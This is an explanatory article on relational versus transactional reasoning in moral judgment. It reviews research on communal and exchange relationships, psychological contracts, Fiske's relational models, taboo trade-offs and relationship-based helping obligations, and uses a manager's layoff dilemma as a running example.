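# Relational and transactional reasoning in moral judgment

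## What do "relational" and "transactional" mean in moral judgment?

People often judge an act partly by whom it affects and the relationship between the people involved. Moral reasoning is relational when it treats that relationship as a reason for or against the act, considering what kind of relationship it is, how long it has lasted and what commitments the people have made. It is transactional when the reason is what someone has given, received, owes or stands to gain in an exchange. Psychologists, philosophers, contract lawyers and management scholars all use some version of this contrast, and some recent research looks for it in language models' answers. In cognitive psychology, "relational reasoning" usually means reasoning by analogy, which is a different subject.

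A hypothetical manager must cut jobs. She can keep either a group of employees who have worked for the firm for nine years or an equally large group of contractors hired eight months ago, but not both. The descriptions of the two groups come from *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (Westover, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Westover gave workplace dilemmas to 300 managers and three language models. In his study the two groups don't compete, because one version of a dilemma concerns the employees and another concerns the contractors. The ethical trade-off is meant to be the same in both versions, but his employees have also "consistently exceeded expectations", so a respondent who favours them may be rewarding good work rather than honouring a long tie. In the manager's case, both groups do the job equally well.

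Relational and transactional reasoning can each support saving either the employees or the contractors, although relational reasoning may seem to favor the employees and transactional reasoning the contractors.

The relational argument for keeping the employees is that they have spent nine years with the firm, arranged their lives around it, and come to trust that it will stand by them. This history creates duties that the firm still has even if it could save on wages by replacing them. One transactional argument for keeping them is that they know the systems and would be expensive to replace. Another is that the firm may owe them for past work. If it paid them less than they were worth when they were new, on the understanding that later years would make up for it, then dismissing them now is defaulting on a debt. The nine years matter a great deal in this argument, but only because they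 affect how much the firm still owes the employees in return for their work.

The transactional argument for keeping the contractors is value for money. *Involuntary Terminations under Explicit and Implicit Employment Contracts* drew on about 260 survey responses from US firms and the personnel files of one large corporation, and found that for most employees, protection against job loss grows with seniority even though their net value to the firm does not. A manager who counted only value would have some reason to consider the senior staff first for layoffs. The relational argument could rest on a personal commitment. Suppose the manager recruited the contractors herself, persuaded them to leave secure jobs, and told them she would see them through the first two years. Their tie to her is only eight months old, but it includes a promise she never made to the long-serving employees, who joined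 under her predecessor.

### Context, reasoning and partiality

We therefore cannot infer much about the manager's reasoning from whom she spared. Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish between the facts of a relationship, the reasons a person draws from it, and the favour they show.

Relational context is the relationship between the parties, whether or not the person judging the case mentions it. Clark-Polner and Clark (2014), in *Understanding and accounting for relational context is critical for social neuroscience*, list six ways in which it can vary: the type of relationship, its character (such as how much trust or commitment it holds), the members' general habits in relationships, its history, its current stage, and the wider network around it. Even two strangers have a relationship on their account, though a thin one. The contractors therefore have a relational context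 too, but it differs from the employees' in at least two respects, since they are contractors rather than staff and have been there for less time. A judge who sides with the employees may be responding to either difference.

Whether reasoning is relational depends on the reasons a person gives. Westover had coders rate relational reasoning from 0 to 5 in a subsample of 800 answers. An answer that notes the employees' long service and then decides on economic grounds scores 1, although it contains no relational reasoning under the definition above, because the only reason it gives is transactional. Answers score 3 when they treat the relationship as creating obligations that modify the calculation, and 5 when they also discuss different types of relationship and set limits to what those relationships demand. High scores therefore depend on skill in argument as well as the weight a person gives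 to the relationship. Someone who wrote only that the firm owes these employees their jobs, and that this settles the matter, would probably score lower than someone who carefully qualified the same duty.

Partiality means giving more weight to some people's interests because of their tie to oneself, and it shows in the verdict. A manager can be partial without reasoning relationally, as when she keeps the people she eats lunch with and defends the choice, perhaps sincerely, with a spreadsheet. She can also reason relationally without being partial. She may conclude that nine years together oblige her to give the employees early warning, an honest explanation and help in finding work, but not to keep them on instead of the contractors. Similarly, an outside consultant who has never met either group can argue that the firm owes something to its old staff without favouring anyone she has ties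 to. A relational context can also exist without relational reasoning or partiality, as when a manager reads the dates of service and sorts the list by cost. Relational reasoning can even occur where there is almost no relationship, as when a chief executive tells last week's recruits that the company is a family.

Westover blurs one of these distinctions when he calls the eight-month contractors the "transactional" version of the context. The label treats a style of reasoning as a property of the people concerned. The case of the manager who gave the contractors her word shows why that is a mistake.

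### Where the contrast comes from

The psychological version of the distinction goes back to Margaret Clark and Judson Mills. In *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (1979), they distinguished communal relationships, in which it is appropriate to give a benefit because the other person needs it, from exchange relationships, in which it is appropriate to give one in return for a benefit already received. Later statements of the theory also count benefits given in the hope of a return as exchange. *Recipient's Mood, Relationship Type, and Helping* (Clark, Powell and colleagues, 1987) gives friends, relatives and romantic partners as the usual examples of communal relationships, and strangers or business contacts as those of exchange. People in a communal relationship feel responsible for each other's welfare, whereas someone who hires a plumber just wants to pay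 for a repair.

If the distinction is real, people should welcome an act in one kind of relationship and dislike the same act in the other. In the first of the 1979 experiments, with 96 male undergraduates, participants who preferred an exchange relationship liked the other person more when that person returned a favour, while participants who wanted a communal relationship liked that person less.

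The second experiment, with 80 female undergraduates, replaced repayment with a request. *Reactions to a Request for a Benefit in Communal and Exchange Relationships* (1977), a University of Maryland thesis, describes a closely matching experiment. Each student worked on a vocabulary task while a television monitor showed another woman doing a similar one. Some students heard that the woman was married, had a child and lived far from the university, and that the two of them would later discuss how their interests differed, which set up an expectation of exchange. Others heard that she was new, knew few people and would discuss common interests with them, which suggested the start of a friendship. After finishing and receiving a point, the woman either helped the student or did not, and then either asked her for a point or did not.

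After she had helped, asking for a point made her more likeable to students who expected exchange and less likeable to those who expected a communal relationship. When she hadn't helped, asking made her less likeable to students who expected exchange. The thesis also predicted that asking without having helped would make her more likeable to students who expected a communal relationship, since a request signals a need, but it found no difference. The abstract of the 1979 article doesn't mention this prediction. So these results are better evidence that people dislike keeping track of favors between friends than that they welcome one another's needs.

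The two conditions differed in more than the relationship on offer, because one promised talk of shared interests and the other talk of differences. Similarity might well raise liking in general, but it would not explain why the same request raised liking in one condition and lowered it in the other, and the theory depends on that reversal. For anyone interested in the manager, a more serious limit is that these relationships lay in the future, and the students had no history with the stranger on the screen. They also reported how much they liked her, which is quite different from judging right and wrong.

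Clark and colleagues later tested the part about need directly. In one of their two studies, a research assistant asked 39 participants for help alphabetising 116 index cards. A faculty member had told half of them that the assistant was sad. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire of communal orientation sorted more cards. In both studies, communally minded participants helped a sad person more than one in a neutral mood, and the others did not, but this effect of sadness was statistically significant only in the study that manipulated the expected relationship. *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* describes an experiment on existing ties, in which pairs worked on a joint task for a shared reward. Strangers typically used pens of different colours so that each person's contribution stayed visible, and friends generally did not.

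The psychologist Daniel Batson thought the difference between communal and exchange relationships was smaller than it looked. He suggested that people follow communal rules to ingratiate themselves, or that the contrast is only a matter of etiquette. In *The Difference between Communal and Exchange Relationships*, Clark and Mills (1993) replied that ingratiation could not explain all the findings, and that communal norms differ from exchange norms even if people follow them for selfish motives. The second reply also applies to moral judgment. A manager may protect old colleagues partly because she wants them to keep liking her. If she justifies this by her tie to them, her reason is still relational, whatever her motives and whether or not the reason is a good one.

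Contract law has its own version of the contrast. From the 1970s on, the legal scholar Ian Macneil objected to the picture of a contract as a discrete deal between parties who share nothing else. He argued that contracts sit inside continuing relations and that unstated understandings govern much of what the parties do. Even someone who buys cigarettes in a shop they will never enter again relies on such understandings, for instance that the shopkeeper will accept a banknote and give change. A relational contract in Macneil's sense is still an exchange, and he lists reciprocity among its norms. His "relational" is therefore wider than Clark and Mills's "communal". He would call a long and trusting partnership between two companies relational, while Clark and Mills would most likely classify it as exchange.

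Denise Rousseau, an organisational psychologist, applied the idea to employment. In an interview, UNSW BusinessThink's *Denise Rousseau on understanding the psychological contract*, she recalls executives in the mid-1980s who said they felt violated as their firms cut staff, and a meeting with Macneil that helped her see those feelings as something like a contract. Rousseau (1989), in *Psychological and implied contracts in organizations*, defined a psychological contract as an individual's belief in a reciprocal obligation between them and the organisation. One of the nine-year employees, for example, could sincerely believe in a promise of lifelong work that nobody else at the firm would recognise. An implied contract, by contrast, is a mutual obligation at the level of the relationship.

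Rousseau also studied dismissals, and her results bear directly on the manager's choice. In 1988 Rousseau and Ronald Anton used policy capturing, a method in which participants judge a series of cases whose details vary and researchers infer how much weight each detail received. The 171 participants, all taking courses in human resource management, gave weight to time on the job and formal commitments when judging both whether a dismissal was fair and whether the employer had an obligation to keep the person. Rousseau and Anton (1991), in *Fairness and implied contract obligations in job terminations*, repeated the exercise with 116 participants and added performance to the details that varied. Time on the job, commitments and present performance affected the judgments, but past performance and future potential did not.

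The weight participants gave to time served looks like relational reasoning, but the ratings cannot establish this, because nine years of service means both a long relationship and many past contributions. Past performance had no detectable effect, which is slight evidence that participants were not adding up contributions, because they would then presumably have cared how good the work was. Participants also judged as bystanders, and Rousseau and Anton warned in 1988 that people who actually lose their jobs may see things differently.

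Researchers disagree about whether the two styles exclude each other. As *Psychological Contracts Organizational* (2023) recounts, Rousseau and her colleagues placed contracts on a continuum from transactional to relational, which suggests that more of one means less of the other. Gasiorowska, Kuzminska and Zaleskiewicz (2025), in *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, ran six studies with 3,252 people in Poland, the United States and Britain, and found two distinct though correlated dimensions. A person can score high on both towards the same colleague, although they expect this to be fairly rare. Two dimensions seem to fit moral argument better than a continuum does. A manager who says that the employees have earned their places, and that dropping them would also be a betrayal, has given two reasons, and the first does not weaken the second. Employment is hard to fit into any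 simple split. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, measured relational norms, the functions that a society expects each type of relationship to serve, and found that Americans expect the tie between boss and employee to serve hierarchy far more than either reciprocity or care.

### Impartiality, special obligation, bias and noise

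Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever holds them. If a typical employee would be out of work for two years and a typical contractor for two months, the employees have more at stake, so an impartial manager does not have to toss a coin. The manager can spare the employees without treating the nine years as a relationship.

A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people, rather than to everyone, because of a relationship, a role or a promise. The firm's duty to pay the contractors' last invoice is an uncontroversial example. Philosophers disagree about whether nine years of working together can create such a duty when nobody promised anything. Special obligations do not require fondness. The manager who gave her word to the contractors is bound by it even if she has come to dislike them.

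Bias is a systematic departure from a correct standard, and noise is variation in judgment that follows no pattern. Suppose a hundred managers judge the manager's file, then judge it again a month later with only the wording changed. If many of them switch sides and nothing in the file accounts for the switches, that is noise, and one can detect it without any view about which group deserves the jobs. If eighty of them keep the employees both times, that is a pattern, but to call it a bias one must also say what the managers should have decided and why. Someone who thinks length of service is irrelevant will say the eighty made the same error, while someone who thinks it creates a duty may question the other twenty.

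Whether reasoning from relationships is systematic is therefore a separate question from whether it is justified. It is systematic if judgments shift in a regular way when the relationship changes and stay the same when only the wording does. It is justified if the relationship really is a reason for the verdict. Experiments can test whether it is systematic, but they cannot establish on their own whether it is justified. Westover makes this point about a similar case, noting that if 95 per cent of people gave more weight to victims they could identify, that would not show whether they ought to. The answers can also differ in practice. A manager who spares her cousins in every round of cuts is easy to predict, but few people would defend her. Another manager, who keeps the long-serving staff one year and the contractors the next, looks erratic from outside, but she may have been right both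 times if she had made different promises each year.

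## How does a relationship change what people judge to be wrong?

An employee who refuses a reasonable order from her boss has usually done something wrong. If she refuses the same order from her roommate, most people would blame the roommate for giving her orders. Psychologists who study such cases think that people expect different relationships to follow different rules and judge an act by the rules of the relationship in which it happens. Closeness doesn't explain the difference between the two cases, because roommates are often closer than bosses and employees.

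### Four relational models

The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed that people everywhere organise their dealings with one another by four basic patterns, which he called relational models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory*, he first combined ideas from Max Weber, Jean Piaget and Paul Ricoeur, then explored the theory among the Moose people of Burkina Faso.

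In communal sharing, people treat what they have as common property and don't track who gave what, as when a family eats from one fridge. In authority ranking, people are ranked, and those higher up may command those below but also owe them protection, as officers do with soldiers. In equality matching, people keep things even, for example by taking turns to babysit. In market pricing, they compare things by a rate or ratio, such as a price, a wage or costs relative to benefits.

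The same object can fall under any of the four kinds of relationship. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) uses the example of a meal. If your mother cooks Thanksgiving dinner, you should hug her, and asking for the bill would hurt her. If a colleague has you to dinner, you should invite them back. A restaurant expects money and would not accept a hug. After a state dinner at the White House, it would be odd to offer the president a hug, a return invitation or money, though you might feel more loyal to him.

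The models also differ in the arithmetic they allow, and Fiske matched them to the four types of scale used in measurement. Communal sharing only sorts people into members and outsiders. Authority ranking puts people in order but doesn't measure the distance between them, so a university can use it to decide that full professors should have bigger offices than assistant professors, but not how much bigger. Equality matching allows addition and subtraction. If you have driven the car pool three times and everyone else has driven five times, you owe two drives.

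Ratios are meaningful only in market pricing. Suppose someone with a Mercedes asks to join a car pool of four and offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because her car is more comfortable. She is valuing a ride in her car at 8/5 of a ride in anyone else's. The others would easily follow her reasoning, since people make similar calculations when they choose a car to buy. But Fiske and Tetlock expect them to find the offer somewhat offensive, because car pool members take turns driving without putting a price on each turn.

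The four models don't include rules for when each one applies. Cultures supply most of those rules, and people within a culture argue about the rest. The manager who must choose between keeping her nine-year employees and her eight-month contractors could use any of the four. She could ask everyone to take a pay cut so that nobody has to leave (communal sharing), protect people in order of seniority (authority ranking), draw lots (equality matching), or keep whoever produces the most per dollar of wages (market pricing). Two people can agree on every fact about the layoffs and still disagree about what would be fair, because one thinks of the firm as a family and the other thinks of it as a market.

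### Moral motives as relationship regulation

Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, developed this into a theory of morality. Any relationship gives people chances to exploit each other. A friend can keep borrowing and never lend, and a boss can take credit for her staff's work. Relationships would collapse if nothing held people back, so people need motives to control their own behaviour and to punish others who break the rules. Rai and Fiske think moral motives serve this purpose.

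They describe one such motive for each model. Unity, which goes with communal sharing, moves people to care for their group and protect it from threats. Hierarchy moves subordinates to obey and superiors to lead and protect. Equality moves people to take turns, return favours and take revenge in kind. Proportionality, the motive for market pricing, moves people to match rewards to contributions and punishments to guilt, and to weigh costs against benefits.

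In the strongest version of the theory, people cannot tell whether an act is right or wrong without knowing the relationship in which it occurs. Dividing food into equal portions is fair among people who follow equality matching. In a strict hierarchy, equal division wrongs the superior, who is entitled to more, and in a close family, measuring portions at all seems petty. Rai and Fiske apply this even to violence, citing a study in which participants condoned the beating of seventeenth-century sailors for insubordination. They suggest the participants were judging by the rules of a hierarchy in which officers could punish their men. They add that we can understand the moral motives behind a practice without condoning it.

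Market pricing is the clearest case of transactional reasoning, so on this theory transactional reasoning is itself one way of relating to people. It has its own duties and its own kind of wrong, which is cheating. Rai and Fiske mention an experiment in which students who thought they were overpaid for proofreading worked harder to make up for it, which suggests that people in market relationships care about more than their own gain. They also quote an example of two friends who share records freely and split the cost of petrol evenly, but when one sells the other a bicycle, the buyer pays the market price. They are still friends when they make the sale, but they think bicycles fall under a different rule from records.

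Relational and transactional reasoning differ in whether people justify a moral judgment by the relationship or by an exchange. But someone who argues from an exchange has already assumed that the parties have the kind of relationship in which exchanges settle what they owe each other. Equality matching complicates the contrast because people who take turns also count what each side has given, though they don't set a price on it and may be counting in order to stay friends.

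A theory with four motives can explain almost any judgment after the fact, and Rai and Fiske provide an example themselves. In 1968, US soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley murdered more than 500 civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. In a footnote, they suggest that Calley may have felt morally motivated because he saw the Vietnamese as a polluting threat to his group (unity), felt bound by orders (hierarchy), wanted to even the score for American deaths (equality), or thought the killings would weaken enemy morale (proportionality). If all four motives can explain the massacre, it is not evidence for any of them. To test the theory, researchers need to know which model people are using before they look at the judgments.

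One way to study how a relationship affects moral judgment is to change the relationship deliberately. In an experiment by Heyman and Ariely that Rai and Fiske describe, people who were offered a small payment for a task put in less effort than people who were offered nothing. Heyman and Ariely suggested that unpaid participants saw the task as a favour and helped as much as they could, while the mention of money led the others to match their effort to the low pay. This fits relational models theory well, but the experiment measured effort rather than moral judgment, and the switch from one relational model to another is Heyman and Ariely's interpretation.

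### Why paying for dinner can offend

If you left forty dollars next to your mother's plate to pay for Thanksgiving dinner, she would be upset, even though you could give her the same amount for her birthday without offending her. Fiske and Tetlock would call the payment a taboo trade-off, meaning a comparison or transaction that violates people's deeply held intuitions about the integrity of a relationship. This typically happens when someone uses the terms of one relational model to value something that belongs to another.

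Their explanation of the offence draws on what philosophers call constitutive incommensurability. Two values are incommensurable in this sense if people believe that weighing them against each other undermines one of them. The dinner is an act of love partly because your mother doesn't expect anything in particular in return. By paying, you treat her as a cook and yourself as a customer, and suggest that this was always your relationship. As Fiske and Tetlock write, "to compare is to destroy". People take the price tag off a present for a similar but milder reason, because neither person wants to think of the gift as a sum of money.

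Fiske and Tetlock also ranked the models by moral weight, with communal sharing first, then authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. They predicted that people would object more to trade-offs that move down this list than to those that move up it, and more to long moves than to short ones. Offering to buy someone's kidney moves it from communal sharing to market pricing, and most Americans find the offer abhorrent. In the American Civil War, wealthy men could pay others to serve in the army for them. This replaced an equal duty with a price, which is a shorter move down the list. It seems wrong today, but they think it seems much less monstrous than buying a kidney. A shopkeeper who lets a hungry customer eat for free also applies the wrong model, but she moves up the list, and people will probably think she is kind.

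The Moose have a similar asymmetry. Mourners bring sheep or goats to a funeral, and can buy one if they don't own a suitable animal. The people who conduct the ceremony may eat or breed the animals but must not sell them. When one of these people needed cash and sold some, everyone feared he would be punished, perhaps with death. Americans follow much the same rule with birthday presents. They may buy presents to give but are not supposed to sell the ones they receive.

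Fiske and Tetlock offered the ranking as a hypothesis, supported mainly by examples and pilot data, and they expected exceptions. They thought equality matching might outrank authority ranking in Melanesia, and authority ranking might outrank communal sharing in some Asian cultures. What counts as taboo varies even more. In nineteenth-century West Africa, people could respectably discuss how many brass rods to exchange for a wife, but asking the price of a millet field was bizarre.

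Experiments better support the distinction between market pricing and the other three kinds of relationship. *The Limits of Fungibility* (McGraw, Tetlock and Kristel, 2003) reports four experiments in which people treated an offer to buy one of their possessions as routine if they had acquired it through a market relationship. If they had acquired it through any of the others, the offer distressed them and they put erratically high values on the object. Sentimental value might explain the high prices, because a pen from your grandfather is worth more to you than an identical one from a shop. It less obviously explains the distress, since you could turn the offer down. The distress makes more sense if people object to being asked to sell.

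McGraw and Tetlock followed this with four scenario studies, which Johar reviewed critically in *The Price of Friendship*. In one, participants said what a man should do when someone offered to buy his pen. Many thought he should not sell it at any price if the offer crossed the boundary between two kinds of relationship. In another, about a watch at a yard sale, participants asked less from a close family friend and expected to pay less when the friend was the seller. In a third, participants found an offer of money more confusing than an offer of a favour in return, but were just as willing to accept it. This suggests that people can feel that an offer breaks the rules and still take it.

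Johar doubted that the scenarios show how people act in real exchanges. A short story about John and his pen includes little besides the relationship, so participants who are asked what he should do will answer with the rule about relationships. Outside the laboratory, people sell many sentimental objects on eBay. Johar also pointed out that buyers wonder why a friend is selling. If they conclude that she needs money, they may pay her more than they would pay a stranger. That would contradict the rule that friends get a discount, but it would still fit the idea that relationships matter, because communal sharing requires responding to a friend's need.

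People also seem to avoid these trade-offs when doing so costs them money. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues (2016) studied purchases that symbolise love, such as those for weddings and funerals. People preferred an expensive, high-quality item to a cheaper one that was equally appealing, searched less for lower prices, and were less willing to negotiate. These buyers avoid having to compare love with money themselves, even though nobody has offered money to a relative.

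But the taboo is weaker than people make it sound. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who respond with outrage to a taboo trade-off often accept it once someone describes it as routine or as a tragic choice. Fiske and Tetlock noted something similar about ordinary life. A lawyer who stays late at the office is trading time with his wife for his career, and the couple can live with this as long as neither of them says so. The trouble starts when a partner at the firm asks him to work past midnight on his wedding anniversary, because he then has to make the same trade-off openly.

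Suppose the manager explains her decision by sending both groups a spreadsheet that shows what each person costs and produces. The contractors may dislike the result but will probably accept the method. If the nine-year employees think of the firm as something like a family, the theory predicts that they will find the spreadsheet insulting, even if it shows that they should keep their jobs.

### Using relational norms to predict moral judgments

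This prediction depends on what people expect of a firm, and Earp and colleagues developed a way to measure such expectations. They asked one group what various relationships are for, then checked whether the answers predicted what other people would call wrong. This avoids the problem with the My Lai example, because the researchers could not choose a relational model after seeing the judgments.

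The researchers adapted a list of functions from the psychologist Daphne Bugental instead of using Fiske's four models, and kept four that concern two people at a time. Care means helping someone without conditions. Hierarchy means coordination between people of unequal status, and reciprocity means coordination between people with equal status or an equal claim on something. Mating covers finding and keeping sexual partners. The first three roughly match Fiske's communal sharing, authority ranking and equality matching, but his fourth model, market pricing, has no function of its own on this list.

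In the first study, 423 Americans, representative of the country by age, race and gender, rated 20 kinds of relationship. For each kind, they imagined the best possible relationship by society's standards and said how far it should serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). The average ratings for three of the relationships are below. The paper doesn't state the hierarchy score for romantic partners in its text, but it follows from the other three scores and the average of all four.

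| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |
| Roommates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |

These averages hide a lot of disagreement about some relationships. Almost everyone thought romantic partners should care for each other. For bosses and employees, the care ratings had a standard deviation of 50 around an average of 8, so many people thought a boss should care for her staff and many others thought she should not. If the manager's employees are just as divided, some will feel betrayed by a purely economic decision and others will think it normal.

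To get acts for people to judge, the researchers wrote 86 short descriptions of things one person might do to another. Fifteen trained judges rated how far each act would weaken or strengthen each function, and were told to ignore whether it was right or wrong. From these ratings an algorithm picked 12 acts, three for each function. One of them, seeing someone cry and walking away, scored −88 for care and −40 for mating, so it mainly weakens care but also does some damage to a sexual relationship.

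In the second study, 1,320 other Americans rated how wrong these acts would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of ten relationships, and the participant rated all 12 acts in that relationship. Participants therefore did not compare, for example, a boss with a spouse. They had also heard nothing about the four functions.

The model predicts that walking away from someone in tears will seem worse between romantic partners than between a boss and employee, because partners score 92 for care and a boss and employee score 8. It also predicts that refusing a reasonable order will seem worse between a boss and employee, who score 85 for hierarchy, than between partners, who score −14. Kinship can't predict either difference, because the people in both pairs are normally unrelated. Closeness predicts the first difference but the reverse of the second, because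 partners are closer than a boss and employee but owe each other less obedience.

Earp and colleagues describe their results as out-of-sample predictions. An out-of-sample test uses data that played no part in building the model. A model tested on the same answers used to build it may do well only because it has fitted chance patterns in them. Here the norms came from one group and the moral judgments from another, so participants could not have made their verdicts consistent with their own earlier ratings. The separation is incomplete, however, because the researchers used the second group's judgments to estimate how much judged wrongness changes with each extra point on the norm scale.

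The norms predicted the judgments well. Earp and colleagues report that they accounted for 63 per cent of the variance in mean wrongness, a measure of how much the judgments differ from one another, in a model that also included how likely each act was in real life and how specifically it targeted a single function. On their own, the norms accounted for 30 per cent of the variance (marginal R² = 0.30). The likelihood of an act accounted for only 8 per cent on its own, so participants were doing more than calling unusual behaviour wrong.

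The two groups answered fairly similar questions, though. Saying that romantic partners should care for each other is almost the same as saying that it is wrong for them not to, so it would have been surprising if the norms had predicted nothing. The comparison with simpler theories is more informative, because those theories also sound plausible and could have predicted the judgments better.

For this comparison, a third group of 85 people rated how close and how interdependent the two people in each relationship would be if it were going well. The researchers worked out kinship themselves. The model with relational norms had a marginal R² of 0.69, and the models with closeness, interdependence and kinship each had 0.44. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.30 above, which comes from a different analysis.

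The models using kinship and the two other rivals to the norms each explained 44 per cent of the variance in wrongness, but most of that presumably comes from other variables that the models share. None of the three rivals had a statistically significant relation to wrongness (for kinship, p = 0.78), and three different predictors this weak are unlikely to produce the same figure by themselves. The useful figure is the difference of 25 percentage points between the norms and these three rivals.

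Some of that difference may come from how the comparison was set up. The norms give each relationship four scores, one for each function, whereas closeness gives it only one. A single score can raise or lower the predicted wrongness of all 12 acts together, but it can't predict that disobedience is worse at work and coldness is worse at home. Closeness might do better if researchers let its effect vary by act. For example, it could well be a good predictor of how wrong people think it is to ignore someone's tears. So the study is good evidence that one general measure of closeness is not enough, but weaker evidence that closeness doesn't matter.

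### Where the model fails

Earp and colleagues also tested the theory by comparing the ten relationships in pairs, 45 in all. For each pair, they calculated how much the two relationships differed in their norms and how much they differed in people's moral judgments. If the theory is right, relationships with similar norms should also produce similar judgments, and they tended to, with a moderate correlation of 0.43.

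The correlation varied widely by function, from 0.69 for mating to 0.50 for care and 0.29 for hierarchy. Of these three, the mating result is the highest but probably the least impressive. People rated acts such as refusing to have sex with someone closer to "not at all wrong" than to "very wrong" in every relationship except romantic partnership, and it is predictable without a theory that, for example, an employee may refuse sex with a boss. For reciprocity the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Differences between relationships in expected reciprocity did not predict differences in how people judged a failure to reciprocate.

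Earp and colleagues suggest that they had merged two kinds of reciprocity: the repayment people expect in exchange relationships, and the mutual help in times of need they expect in communal ones. This could make the prediction less accurate. In the table, roommates score 87 for reciprocity and romantic partners 85, so the model treats them as almost identical. But a roommate who never pays her half of the electricity bill has failed to reciprocate, while a husband who earns nothing during a year of illness has not, as long as he would support his wife if she were ill.

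This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier experiments on communal and exchange relationships, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. Participants expected reciprocity from most relationships, so the result may also reflect limited variation in the data. In either case, the failure affects the part of the theory closest to transactional reasoning. The study supports the idea that people judge coldness and disobedience by the relationship in which they happen, but it doesn't yet show the same for unpaid debts.

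The acts were also mild, such as checking a phone while a partner tells a sad story. The researchers chose mild acts because moral psychology has relied heavily on extreme and bizarre cases, and they consider the model's ability to detect subtle differences a strength. The differences do seem to be small. In one of their analyses, each extra point on the norm scale adds an estimated 0.10 to 0.15 points of wrongness. If these are points on the original scales, as they appear to be, the gap of about 85 points in care between romantic partners and a boss and employee would add roughly 8 to 13 points of wrongness out of 100. These results don't show whether relationships matter more or less when the act is a serious betrayal or a beating, the cases about which Rai and Fiske make their boldest claims.

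All the participants lived in the United States, and the norms would probably look different elsewhere. Earp and colleagues cite research in which Hindus in Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider range of people, including strangers, than residents of New Haven did. In another study, American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, and Egyptian wives thought the reverse. Such differences would be consistent with the model, which says judgments follow the norms of a particular society. A proper test would measure the norms in Mysore and see whether they predict judgments there.

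The larger gap for the manager's choice is that participants judged types of relationship with no history. They read about a boss and an employee without being told whether the two had worked together for nine years or eight months. The norms for bosses and employees would lead to the same prediction in both cases. Each question also concerned only two people, so a participant could say that it is wrong to let down an employee without having to say who should lose a job instead.

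## What do people judge when someone close and a stranger compete?

Suppose a stranger and a cousin you haven't spoken to in years move into your building on the same day, and you have time to carry furniture for only one of them. Other psychologists have studied conflicts like this, though Earp and colleagues did not. People usually favour the person they are close to, but how strongly they do so, and whether they approve of it, depend on whether they are thinking about help, harm or a friend's crime.

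### Helping a stranger instead of a relative

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, gave 209 Americans eight short stories. In some stories, only one person needed help, and the main character helped. In others, a relative and a stranger both needed help, and the main character helped only one of them. Participants rated how morally good the character was from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good).

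| Whom the character helped | Nobody else needed help | The other person needed help too |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 6.27 | 4.91 |
| Relative | 6.07 | 5.35 |

Helping a stranger earned slightly more praise than helping a relative when only one of them needed help, but less when both did. Both choices were rated lower when two people needed help, presumably because one went without, but ratings dropped by 1.36 points if that person was a relative and by only 0.72 if it was a stranger.

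McManus and colleagues explain both results in terms of obligation. Someone who helps a stranger does more than duty requires, because people owe strangers nothing in particular. But people do owe something to a cousin, so someone who helps a stranger instead of a cousin neglects a duty in order to do an optional good deed.

These ratings don't amount to blame, though, because participants still thought that a person who chose the stranger was fairly good. Average ratings fell below the midpoint only when a character helped nobody. In a later study, 305 people rated characters on a scale from 1 to 9. Characters who helped nobody, such as John, who stays in his flat and plays video games, averaged 4.80 if they neglected a stranger and 4.28 if they neglected a relative, both slightly below the midpoint of 5. Characters who helped a stranger instead of a relative averaged 5.80.

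In ordinary stories like these, people in all five studies gave lower ratings to the character who chose the stranger. The extra praise for helping a stranger when no relative needed help is less certain. It was significant in the first two studies but not in similar stories in the other three, and it appeared again when the researchers combined the studies in a meta-analysis.

John's story may suggest that people think blood ties alone create duties, since his cousin is a stranger in every respect except descent. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) examined this in two experiments with 1,310 people, reported in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*. In the earlier work, participants judged obligations only after learning what the character did, so someone who disliked John for snubbing his cousin might have decided that he must have broken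 a duty. To avoid this, McManus and colleagues asked participants to rate the obligation before they read what the character did.

Participants thought people had stronger obligations to siblings than to cousins, and to cousins than to strangers. But these differences were more strongly associated with what participants assumed about the relationship, such as how close the two people were and how often they had helped each other, than with their degree of kinship. People may expect more of relatives largely because relatives have usually done more for each other. That might help explain why kinship predicted so little in Earp and colleagues' comparison.

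Obligation also explained only part of the pattern. Participants who saw a bigger difference in obligation also saw a bigger difference in character when the helper chose between two people, but not when only one person needed help. So obligation explains well why people think less of John for choosing the stranger, but less well why they give him extra credit for helping a stranger when his cousin isn't there.

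John's cousin and the stranger needed the same thing, so his choice made little difference to how much good he did. *Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) asked about people who could do more good by helping distant strangers, for example a larger number of people in another country, than by helping a few friends. Participants generally approved of helping either group when there was no conflict. They thought it less acceptable to help the distant group at the expense of the close one, even though this did more good. Strangers abroad are physically far away as well as unfamiliar, but in the published version (2022), social distance still lowered approval when the researchers matched physical distance. Relationships therefore affect people's judgments even when one option does more good than the other.

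### Sacrificing one person to save five

In the trolley dilemma, a runaway train is about to kill five strangers, and you can save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save them only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the train's path. In *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, Hao, Liu and Li (2015) gave both dilemmas to 999 college students in China. They varied whether the one person was a relative, a best friend, someone the student disliked, a criminal or a stranger. In the first experiment, 65 students judged a milder version in which a rolling ball would injure people. In the second, 306 judged the fatal version with each of the five possible victims, and in the third, 628 judged it with only one.

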